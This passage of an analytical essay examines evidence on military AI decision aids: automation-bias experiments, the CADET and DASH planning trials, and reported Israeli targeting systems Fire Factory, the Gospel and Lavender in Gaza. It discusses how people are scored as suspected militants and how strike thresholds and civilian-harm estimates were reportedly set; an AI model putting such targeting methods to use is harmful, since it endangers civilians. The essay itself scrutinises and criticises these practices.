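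In the second experiment, people were right less than half the time after the robot disagreed with them. The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, and across all rounds it lowered accuracy by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that communicated through a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

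Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, they never learned whether they had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who were more confident at first were less likely to change their answer. The experiments therefore show how readily uncertain people follow advice when they have no evidence that it is any good, but not whether they would keep following an adviser after seeing it fail. Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task was nothing like real military targeting and that they did not recruit people with military expertise.

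### Does training help?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

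Cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice, compared with 23 per cent for the public. Elsewhere the paper gives lower rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent without explaining the difference. By the lower count, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The description made little difference to how often the public switched. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training, but said they could not prove the cause.

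A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that the cadets were better at the task and so had less need of advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, in nine countries, and the cadets in 2025, after several more years of public exposure to AI.

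How the cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing is also an odd measure of good judgement, because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The experiment made advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. The cadets could not have known this, and it is sensible to consider a test record. But a reviewer who relies on one will be misled if the tests were poor or if conditions have changed since.

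The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects trust in it. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore do harm if it gives officers confidence in a system without teaching them where it fails. However, the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

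In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the research centre CSET, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents involving cars, airliners and air-defence missiles. They concluded that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

### Rejecting good advice

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

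Such cases make it hard to judge reviewers by how often they reject a recommendation. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad. One officer approves all of them. Another rejects 5 of the bad ones but also 18 of the good ones. Whether the second officer does better depends on how much worse it is to bomb the wrong building than to miss the right one.

In an online experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also relied on the AI too much, putting less effort into checking when its predictions were confident.

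Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy for their task was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Applied to strikes, this policy would remove human review from the cases in which the machine was confident but wrong, and a mistaken strike, unlike an error about a fact, can't be corrected later.

### When an explanation helps

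Explanations should help if reviewers miss errors because they do not know how a machine reached its answer. Tolcott and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk that gives some support for this. People solved problems together with an expert system, and those who had learned how it reasoned did better, even when their own method differed from the system's. But the participants were not experts, and the task was simple enough to learn in a short session.

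Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question a machine's answer and check it independently. Kahn and colleagues add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. TEMPLAR's 250 pages of explanation were demanding, but nobody measured their effect on trust.

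Another proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Their own results suggest this is not always enough. Their participants could take as long as they wanted to give a first answer before the robot spoke, but most still changed it when the robot disagreed. The mark on the image had disappeared by then, so they had nothing to check the robot's answer against.

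Reviewers are most likely to find an error when the explanation includes something they can check. "This base has a high benefit-to-cost ratio" gives a targeteer little to check. "Attack the aircraft in the open: one aircraft, one F-16, 10 per cent fewer enemy sorties" would probably have revealed the fault in the 1989 system, because a targeteer knows that one parked aircraft is not a tenth of a base's 45. Tolcott and colleagues recommended a display that would put the user's preferred target beside the system's and break down both scores, with more detail on request. They also wanted the system to highlight any value that had changed since the user last looked. They did not test this display. Like the Strategy Development Assistant, it could not have shown a fact that nobody had recorded.

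## Machine plans judged against staff plans: CADET and DASH

The reports on TATR, KNOBS and TEMPLAR do not compare the programs' plans with plans that officers made for the same task. Two later American projects made that comparison. Around 2000, researchers tested CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), an expert system that planned ground battles for the U.S. Army. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software proposed attacks and other actions to battle managers, who direct forces during a battle.

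In both projects, the software planned much faster than people. CADET's plans got about the same grades as the officers' plans, and the best DASH software produced workable plans far more reliably than people did. But both projects judged the plans on paper or on a screen, and neither has published a comparison of what happened when forces carried them out.

### From an outline to hundreds of tasks

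The commander of an Army brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, usually gives the planning staff a sketch and a short written statement for each candidate plan, called a course of action. The staff work out which unit does what and when, and how the enemy might respond. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a table with a column for each period and a row for each kind of activity, such as movement, artillery or supply.

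The Carnegie Group, a company in Pittsburgh, began developing CADET in 1996 to do this second job. The Army paid for most of the work, with a contribution from DARPA. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), an outline typically contained 2 to 20 high-level tasks. CADET expanded it into as many as 500 detailed ones in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

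CADET added 10 to 20 tasks at a time, starting with the most important and most constrained. Its knowledge base had a procedure for breaking each type of task into smaller ones. If artillery had to lay a minefield, for example, the procedure checked whether the guns were in range and had enough fuel and ammunition, and added a move or a resupply if needed. CADET then assigned units, found routes, and estimated time, supplies and losses before it expanded the next group of tasks.

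Timing shows why it had to do these things together. Suppose one unit must start seizing a hill between 30 minutes and two hours before another starts securing it. If the first unit can start between 06:00 and 07:00, the second must start between 06:30 and 09:00. If the second unit is not free until 08:30, it must start between 08:30 and 09:00. The first unit then cannot start before 06:30, because that would be more than two hours before the second could start.

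CADET also added the enemy's probable reactions to its plans. For example, when one brigade passes through another's lines, both are exposed to artillery. One rule checked for enemy guns within range and, if there were any, added an enemy artillery attack to the plan. A second rule added tasks for locating those guns and firing back. CADET stopped there because its builders found further steps too uncertain to be useful.

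If CADET could not satisfy a constraint, it highlighted the conflict and finished the rest of the plan. The builders preferred this to having it search for a conflict-free plan because officers often knew a way round the problem or were willing to accept the risk. The builders also put less emphasis on the mixed-initiative planning used in KNOBS and TEMPLAR. Users could approve the expansion in small steps, but after a few tries they usually let CADET produce the whole plan and edited it afterwards.

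CADET filled in the details of a battle that a person had already imagined. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) points out that it did not look ahead by playing out the battle, and made no allowance for fear, confusion or human error. Kott and colleagues acknowledged that the rules might predict an enemy move that was easy to counter. A competent enemy would avoid such a move, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong.

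### Nine judges and disguised plans

Kott and colleagues took five scenarios from past Army exercises, all brigade attacks but with different terrain, forces and enemies. For each scenario they had the commander's outline and the matrix that a staff had written by hand. They gave CADET the same outlines without adapting its knowledge base. A retired Army officer then reviewed CADET's plans and changed or deleted 2 to 3 per cent of the entries, so the staff plans were compared with machine plans that a person had edited.

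The researchers made two versions of every plan, with the same content in both. One version of each staff plan kept the staff's wording, and the other used standard terms and correct spelling to make it look like a computer's work. One version of each CADET plan kept the machine's style, and the other had added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations.

Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them on active duty and all of them majors or above, graded four plans each. No officer saw two plans for the same scenario, and nobody told them how any plan had been made. They gave each plan one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness, with 5 meaning typical quality at the time. They also described how each plan compared with what they usually saw.

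| | CADET and one editor | Army staffs |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all versions | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Average grade, undisguised versions | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Work per plan | about 0.4 person-hours | about 16 person-hours (estimate) |

Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) report in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that CADET had the higher average in two of the five scenarios, the staffs in two, and the fifth was a draw.

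Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved time "without loss of quality", but their data don't support so strong a claim. Nine judges each reviewed four plans, giving 36 reviews, or about 18 for each side, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2. By a rough calculation, CADET's plans could truly be anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better than the staff's. The experiment makes it unlikely that CADET's plans were hopeless by the judges' standards, but it could easily have missed a difference of one point.

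The saving in time is more convincing, though its size depends on how one counts. The researchers had no records of how long the staffs had worked, so they used estimates from participants and observers of similar exercises, who thought four or five officers would need three to four hours. CADET took less than two minutes and its editor about 20. Together they needed about one-fortieth of the labour and finished in roughly a tenth of the time. These figures exclude the time needed to enter the commander's outline, on the grounds that a future headquarters would receive it in digital form.

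### What the judges were grading

Kott and colleagues disguised some of the plans to test whether officers marked a plan down for looking like a computer's work. They found no such bias, and their averages hint at the opposite. The four sets of plans had average grades from 3.9 to 5.0, and the text gives the averages for the two undisguised sets. The overall figures imply that the staff plans averaged about 5 when they looked machine-made, and the CADET plans about 4 when they looked handmade.

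The same staff plans therefore gained about a point from standard terms and correct spelling, and the CADET plans lost about 0.4 from the added mistakes. Averaged over both, a tidy appearance raised the score by about 0.75 of a point, while who had made the plan changed it by 0.2. With so few reviews this may be chance, but it is a reason for caution about expert approval, because a judge reading hundreds of table entries may partly be grading how clear and careful they look.

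The judges also disagreed a good deal about the same plan. Some strongly disliked the length of CADET's matrices, so a shorter printout of the same plan might have scored higher. These judges seemed from their comments to think that staff officers had wasted time on needless detail, which suggests that the disguise worked on them.

There is a further problem with asking officers whether CADET's plans were realistic. The program estimated losses with a formula adapted from the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy. In simplified form, leaving out terrain and posture:

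attacker's losses ∝ (defender's strength ÷ attacker's strength)^0.41

The formula for the defender's losses uses the same ratio with an exponent of −0.41. If the attacker doubles its strength, its own loss rate falls by about a quarter and the defender's rises by about a third.

Ground and colleagues report that Dupuy's original equations did not give the results users expected, so they changed the equations and coefficients to fit the views of panels of officers. A program tuned to agree with officers will look realistic to other officers, so their approval is not evidence of whether its predicted losses would match those of a real battle. The panels may still have been right about modern forces.

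### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

In the grading experiment, the judges saw only finished plans. An earlier trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, put the program in the hands of planners. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, describe how an Army laboratory combined CADET with tools for entering a commander's sketch and statement, then tested the system over three days with eight majors and lieutenant colonels. (Kott and colleagues later wrote that each of the two teams had eight officers, but the original report has eight in all.)

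The officers trained for four hours on the first day. On the second day, four of them planned an operation by hand while the other four used the software. On the third day, the groups switched methods and planned a similar operation. Both times, each group had to produce three courses of action and a detailed matrix for the one it preferred.

The officers who used the software changed only 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in CADET's matrix, which Rasch and colleagues took to mean that the officers agreed with the rest. However, the officers also had difficulty understanding the matrix, although its format was familiar. The researchers suspected that such a table is a good way to record one's own thinking but a poor way to explain it to someone else. If so, the small number of changes is weak evidence of agreement, because an officer who cannot follow a table will also leave most of it alone.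 Automation bias could also have kept the number of changes low.

The two methods produced roughly the same estimates of mission length and friendly losses. These estimates came from the program or the officers, so they do not show that the plans would have worked equally well.

Rasch and colleagues thought the software could cut several hours from the analysis of a plan. All the saving came after the outline was in the computer, and entering it was not necessarily quicker than drawing it by hand. They made no claim of statistical significance because they had only two groups and two days of planning.

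The trial was also meant to address a worry that computer-aided plans would be unimaginative and easy for an enemy to predict. Rasch and colleagues saw no sign of this, and pointed out that the officers had invented the courses of action themselves. That is a fair answer about imagination, but predictability is harder to rule out, because an enemy would learn the patterns in CADET's plans by facing many of them, and this trial had no enemy.

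CADET did show officers requirements they had overlooked, an advantage that can be confirmed without a battle. Ground and colleagues list the common errors in manual planning as leaving units unused, relying on support that is out of range, and giving a unit more than it can do. Officers planning continuous drone surveillance of a target, for instance, tended to forget the time needed for refuelling and maintenance, and CADET showed them what continuous coverage would require. If a drone can watch for four hours but then needs four more to fly back, be serviced and return, at least two drones are needed.

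### DASH: many teams and many options

DASH tested several competing tools instead of one program. The Air Force team responsible for the Advanced Battle Management System, a project to modernise how the service commands its forces, runs the experiments at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Software developers work there beside the battle managers who try out their tools.

In the first round, in mid-2025, developers spent two weeks building the tools that staff officers then used in simulated combat. A MilitarySpot account that appears to describe this round lists four industry teams and one Air Force coding team working with American and Canadian battle managers. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that decisions came seven times faster.

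The second round, DASH 2, was closest to strike planning. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* explains that the task was to develop options for striking a given set of targets. The software therefore did not choose what to attack, but it did more than CADET, which needed a person to outline the attack first.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reported that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reported that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, an average of more than 300 per problem.

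Officers have given very different figures for the speed. Col. John Ohlund, who leads the experiments, said the machines were 16 times faster. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude put the figure at about 400, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The two may have been measuring different things. A system that answers 16 times faster and gives 30 times as many options each time produces 480 times as many options per minute, fairly close to Claude's number. This is a guess, since neither officer explained his figure this way.

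Claude also said that not all of the machines' plans would work, and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. A Royal Australian Air Force summary calls the DASH 2 recommendations "comparably accurate", which may well be true, since people's plans do not always work either. But a battle manager with 300 options would still have to check them. If only 5 per cent were unworkable, 15 of the plans would be bad, and reading all 300 at a minute each would take five hours.

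The systems ranked their options, so a battle manager would probably look at only the first few. The most useful figure would then be how often the top-ranked plan works. The average for the whole list could be high even if the first choice was poor, and many bad options at the bottom might do no harm.

### 97 per cent against 48

The third round took place in September 2025. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the official account, describes six industry teams and one Air Force team working with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included long-range attacks and moving aircraft to new bases. The software took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. People typically took about 19 minutes.

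Ohlund said the best machine solutions were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for people. This is the strongest published result in favour of machine planning, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

One weakness of the comparison is that it sets the best software against typical human performance. If the leading tool scored 97 per cent and the other six averaged 60, the average for all seven would be about 65 per cent. That would still beat the human figure, but by much less. An Air Force that buys only the best tool may care most about the top score, but it would need to test that tool again on new problems, because the winner of any contest probably had some luck.

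The standard is also unclear, because Ohlund gave the percentages without saying who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force ran the experiment and set the terms of the comparison. If viability mostly meant having enough fuel and arriving on time, the test favoured the machines, because programs are good at checking fuel and timing. If experienced battle managers judged the tactics without knowing who had made each plan, the result would be far more impressive.

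The human score of 48 per cent is surprisingly low. Either trained operators produce unworkable plans about half the time, which would be a strong argument for the software, or the experiment made their job unusually hard, for example by giving them unfamiliar problems or less help than they would have in a real headquarters. In that case, the score would be a poor guide to how staffs normally perform.

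Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. Ohlund said his team had not observed any hallucinations, meaning invented facts presented as true. That is encouraging, but a plan with no invented facts can still send the tankers to the wrong place, and observers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

The published DASH figures also do not separate results by type of software, so they cannot show which method plans best. CADET was an expert system, with rules that specialists could read and change. Breaking Defense calls the tools in the first DASH round "agentic AI", a loose term for software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The question of hallucinations suggests that some of these tools used language models, which are trained on large amounts of text,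 but others may have relied on optimisation or written rules.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a two-week experiment called MASH, for Multi-DASH. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, explains that it combined software from the earlier rounds to test how well the tools worked together. The data analysis was still unfinished in July. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund as saying early trends again pointed to much faster decisions. There was no new figure for the share of workable plans to compare with the 97 per cent.

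ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week DASH event in which a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew. The Air Force's research laboratory had built government-owned software that let competing companies' tools run together. The officials quoted were pleased with how easily the tools and the crew worked together and said that good software could free up some of an operator's attention. These results are useful to an organisation buying software, but they do not show whether the plans were good.

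Tools that are joined together also need to be tested together. If one tool picks the aircraft, a second plans the route and a third schedules the tankers, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of error, all three will be right in only about 91 per cent of plans. The result could be worse if the tools rest on conflicting assumptions, as KNOBS and the target-ranking program TPA did.

### The missing comparison

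The CADET grading experiment and the third DASH round have almost opposite strengths.

| | CADET grading | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One expert system | Tools from seven teams, of unspecified types |
| Judges | Nine officers, not told who made the plans | Not identified by Ohlund |
| Measure | Grades from 1 to 10 | Share of plans judged viable |
| Result | 4.2 for CADET, 4.4 for staffs | 97% for the best software, 48% for people |
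| Time | About 22 minutes, against 3 to 4 hours | Under 1 minute, against about 19 |

CADET's researchers published their method in enough detail for others to find its weaknesses. DASH used more and newer software, and its battle managers worked with the tools as they might in a headquarters. An experiment that kept DASH's setting but hid the authorship of the plans and published the grades, as CADET did, would clearly improve on both and would not be hard to arrange.

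It would still be a test of opinion. The evidence does not include a comparison of outcomes, which would show whether forces following machine plans achieve their objectives more often, with fewer losses and less harm to civilians, than forces following staff plans.

Real operations are unlikely to provide direct evidence of whether machine plans succeed more often than staff plans. Suppose that staff plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and machine plans 70 per cent. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 350 operations of each kind, all reasonably alike. Commanders also change their plans once the fighting starts, so a success may owe little to the original plan.

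Exercises against an opponent who is free to respond would be a practical first step, since they can be repeated and would at least expose plans that depend on a foolish enemy. Planners could also compare a plan's predictions with what happens in an operation. A CADET plan might contain hundreds of estimates of when units would arrive, how much fuel they would use and how many vehicles they would lose, so even one operation could show whether the estimates were consistently too optimistic.

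## Israel's Fire Factory, Gospel and Lavender

CADET and the DASH tools made plans for exercises and sample problems, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used newer targeting software in a real war, in the Gaza Strip from October 2023. Public debate about the war often confuses three systems. Fire Factory turns a list of approved targets into a plan for an air raid. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends targets, mainly buildings. Lavender, by most accounts, scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

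| | Fire Factory | The Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Data on targets the military has approved | Intelligence from many sources, details secret | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents |
| Output | Munition loads, priorities, assignments to aircraft, a schedule | Recommended targets | A score from 1 to 100 for each person |
| What people do next | Approve the raid plan | Compare the recommendation with their own identification | Disputed |
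| Who described it | IDF officials | The IDF, a former chief of staff, unnamed officers | Six unnamed officers, whose account the IDF rejects |

### Fire Factory

Fire Factory is the closest known successor to the planning programs of the 1980s. Most public information about it comes from Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), which appeared three months before the war and also ran in The Japan Times (2023). The program takes data about approved targets, calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. TATR, BATTLE and TEMPLAR each did part of this.

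An unnamed IDF official said that people vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans. Inquirer Technology's *Israel AI facilitates military operations* cites Colonel Uri, the head of the military's digital transformation, as saying that work which used to take hours now took minutes, plus time for human review.

Neither officer explained the method. An "artificial intelligence model" could be a set of written rules, a numerical optimiser or a model trained on past raids. It is also unclear what moves a target up the list. For instance, a formula that rewards the number of targets hit per aircraft would rank a cluster of easy targets above a difficult one that matters more to the commander.

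According to the Bloomberg report, a separate recommendation system proposes the targets. Some later legal writing says Fire Factory does this, which the report does not support. A mistake in the approved list would carry over into Fire Factory's plan, as it would have with KNOBS. The report mentions no comparison of Fire Factory's plans with plans made by staff officers.

### The Gospel

The IDF has publicly acknowledged the Gospel, describing it in a statement quoted by Northeast Herald as a system that rapidly extracts current intelligence and gives a recommendation to a human researcher. The goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the researcher's own identification. A match is good evidence only if the researcher reaches an answer independently. Researchers who see the recommendation first may simply follow it, as many people did in the experiments on review.

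The best-known account of how officers used the Gospel is +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with its sister publication, Local Call. It relies on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. A former intelligence officer said a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. A source from the division that produces targets said the staff worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt judged by how many targets they generated.

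Estimates of the system's output differ widely. Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said that in the fighting of May 2021 "the machine" produced 100 new targets a day, compared with 50 a year in Gaza previously. He seems to have meant the whole division, including its hundreds of officers and soldiers, and not only its software. A former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that on some days there were 400 new targets, half of which were hit the same day. A lecturer interviewed for OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) estimated about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, or about 17 to 20 a day. They may have been counting different things, such as raw suggestions and approved targets.

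By the IDF's count, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. In 2021 it had struck 1,500 in 11 days, about 136 a day. These figures don't show how many targets the automated systems produced, because some of the 15,000 could have come from old files, from analysts working by hand or from troops on the ground.

RUSI, a defence research institute in London, doubted that the Gospel could create targets on its own. To do so, it would have to combine many kinds of data, judge how reliable each item was and assemble a usable file, which would put it far ahead of other known military systems. That doubt fits the IDF's description of a tool that makes recommendations, but it does not show that people examined the recommendations they received.

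Commanders also had to decide which kinds of building to attack. +972's sources listed four categories of target: ordinary military targets, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. By the IDF's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. Three of the sources said bombing power targets was meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said every attack had a legitimate military target. A program can correctly identify that Hamas uses one floor of a tower, but commanders still have to decide whether destroying the tower is justified.

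The Gospel may also have learned from lopsided data. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research group, found that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the cases they examined and rejected. For example, if analysts had examined 100 buildings with rooftop antennas, found a command post in 10, and kept only those 10 in the data, an antenna would have looked like a much better sign of a command post than it was.

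### How Lavender is said to work

Most claims about Lavender come from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Fortune (2024) noted that their claims could not be verified independently.

By their account, the military gave Lavender information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which characteristics they shared, looked for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

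Two officers had described a similar tool in public without using the name Lavender. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, listed clues that someone may be a militant, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. In a lecture in February 2023, "Colonel Yoav", the head of the unit's AI centre, described software that the military first used in 2021 to find "new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this software was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology.

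Human Rights Watch identified the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain people whom analysts have labelled as militants and a much larger group whom nobody has labelled. Suppose the program starts with 100 labelled militants and picks out 50 more people with similar habits. Those 50 could be unknown militants or the labelled militants' relatives and neighbours, and someone has to investigate them to find out, because the data alone cannot show which.

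The officers gave examples of people whom the program had wrongly flagged:

- police and civil defence workers
- relatives of militants
- people with the same name and nickname as a militant
- people using a phone that a militant had once owned

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The program would then tend to give high scores to other people who communicated like those employees.

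### From a score to an approved strike

According to the officers, Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found it 90 per cent accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists of junior suspects without examining the intelligence behind each name.

A senior officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the suspect was a man, usually by voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check would catch some of the program's errors, but not if it had selected the wrong man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a suspect had apparently entered his home.

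B. also defended the system because he trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that there was not enough time to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept some mistakes. Grief can distort judgement, and both arguments support using a score to decide whom to investigate, but they do not show that it was safe to skip the investigation.

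The sources also disagree about timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended around the time the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. Another source said everyone on those lists went into the tracking programs a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. The number of strikes that began with a Lavender score is therefore unknown.

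### The IDF's account

The IDF disputes both the description of Lavender and the account of the review. It told the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Commanders must then weigh each strike's military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

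In April 2024, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender, according to UPI (2024). In a paper published that June, the IDF (2024) presented Lavender and the Gospel as tools for processing intelligence and objected that the media reports relied on unidentified sources.

That objection is fair, but the denial is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture, in which he described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. Both could be true if the military does not count a ranking as a prediction, or if it no longer used that tool in 2023. The directives show what analysts were supposed to do, but not how long an analyst spent on a case in October 2023, and the IDF has not published records that would show this.

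### What 90 per cent measured

If the army checked a random sample of 300 people, a result of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so sampling error was probably a minor problem. It matters more what the staff counted as correct and whether the result still applied when officers changed the threshold.

+972 is inconsistent about what the sample measured. In one passage, the measure is affiliation with Hamas. In another, the remaining 10 per cent did not belong to Hamas's military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might count as a correct result by the first standard and an error by the second. The staff who checked the sample may also have used some of the same intelligence as the program, and so could have repeated its mistakes.

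B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold. This would probably have raised the error rate. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80 and 9,000 of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 60 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 are militants. The list now has 20,000 names and 4,000 errors, so the error rate has risen from 10 to 20 per cent without any change to the program.

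The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 mistakes, but the sample behind that rate may have come from a shorter list with a higher threshold. A rough check suggests that the rate for the peak list was higher. +972 had earlier reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If everyone on the list was supposed to belong to Hamas, at least 7,000 names, or 19 per cent, must have been wrong. The list may also have included members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimate of 30,000 was approximate, so this is only a reason to doubt that the rate was as low as 10 per cent.

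### Why it does not measure the strikes

Even a perfect list of militants would not guarantee that a strike hit the right person. If there were a 90 per cent chance that the identification was right, a 90 per cent chance that the suspect still had the tracked phone, and a 90 per cent chance that he was at home when the bomb landed, only about 73 strikes in 100 would hit the intended militant, assuming the chances are independent. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that a militant had given to a son, brother or someone else. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place.

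The error rate also doesn't count the other people in the house. An officer called A. gave the example of one militant at home with ten civilians. If 100 such strikes killed everyone inside, and ten of the suspects were not militants, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 other people. Better identification could prevent the ten mistaken strikes and spare 110 people, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900 civilians.

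Much of the harm comes from the decision to attack people at home. +972's sources said commanders chose homes because suspects were easier to find there, and that they extended the practice from senior militant commanders to militants of any rank. Two sources said the IDF allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect early in the war. B. said the limit fell to five and later rose again. The IDF denies setting such limits for whole categories of target.

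The choice of weapon could add to the harm. Three officers said that strikes on junior suspects used only unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house. Such a bomb could score highly in weaponeering because damage expectancy does not count harm to neighbours. The IDF answered that most of its munitions were guided and that aircraft computers made the unguided ones precise. CNN had reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 per cent were unguided. The officers' account and the IDF's could both be true, since neither the IDF's claim nor the US estimate is specific to strikes on junior suspects.

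Planners also needed to know how many civilians were present. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of an IDF website that seemed to come from systems for tracking evacuations and projecting civilian harm. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them.

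A block average can be badly wrong for a single house. If half the people in a block have left, a program might assume that five people remain in a home of ten, when all ten have stayed and taken in relatives. Checking Lavender's scores would not reveal this error.

### The legal dispute

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, to presume a person is a civilian when in doubt, and to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that a suspicion score undermines that presumption, because clues such as a new phone or a shared chat group are neither illegal nor threatening. It also objects that nobody can properly scrutinise the criteria the program has learned. It acknowledges that it could not document when the tools were used or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

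UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, linked the AI systems to higher civilian casualties and described the attacks as crimes against humanity and potential genocide, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). That accusation concerns the conduct of the whole war, so evidence about one program's accuracy could not prove or disprove it.

The IDF replies that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its analysts confirm their membership. It adds that the law judges a commander on the information available before a strike, not on the result. This is the right test, but a known error rate and an expected number of civilian deaths are available before a strike, so a commander who has them must take them into account.

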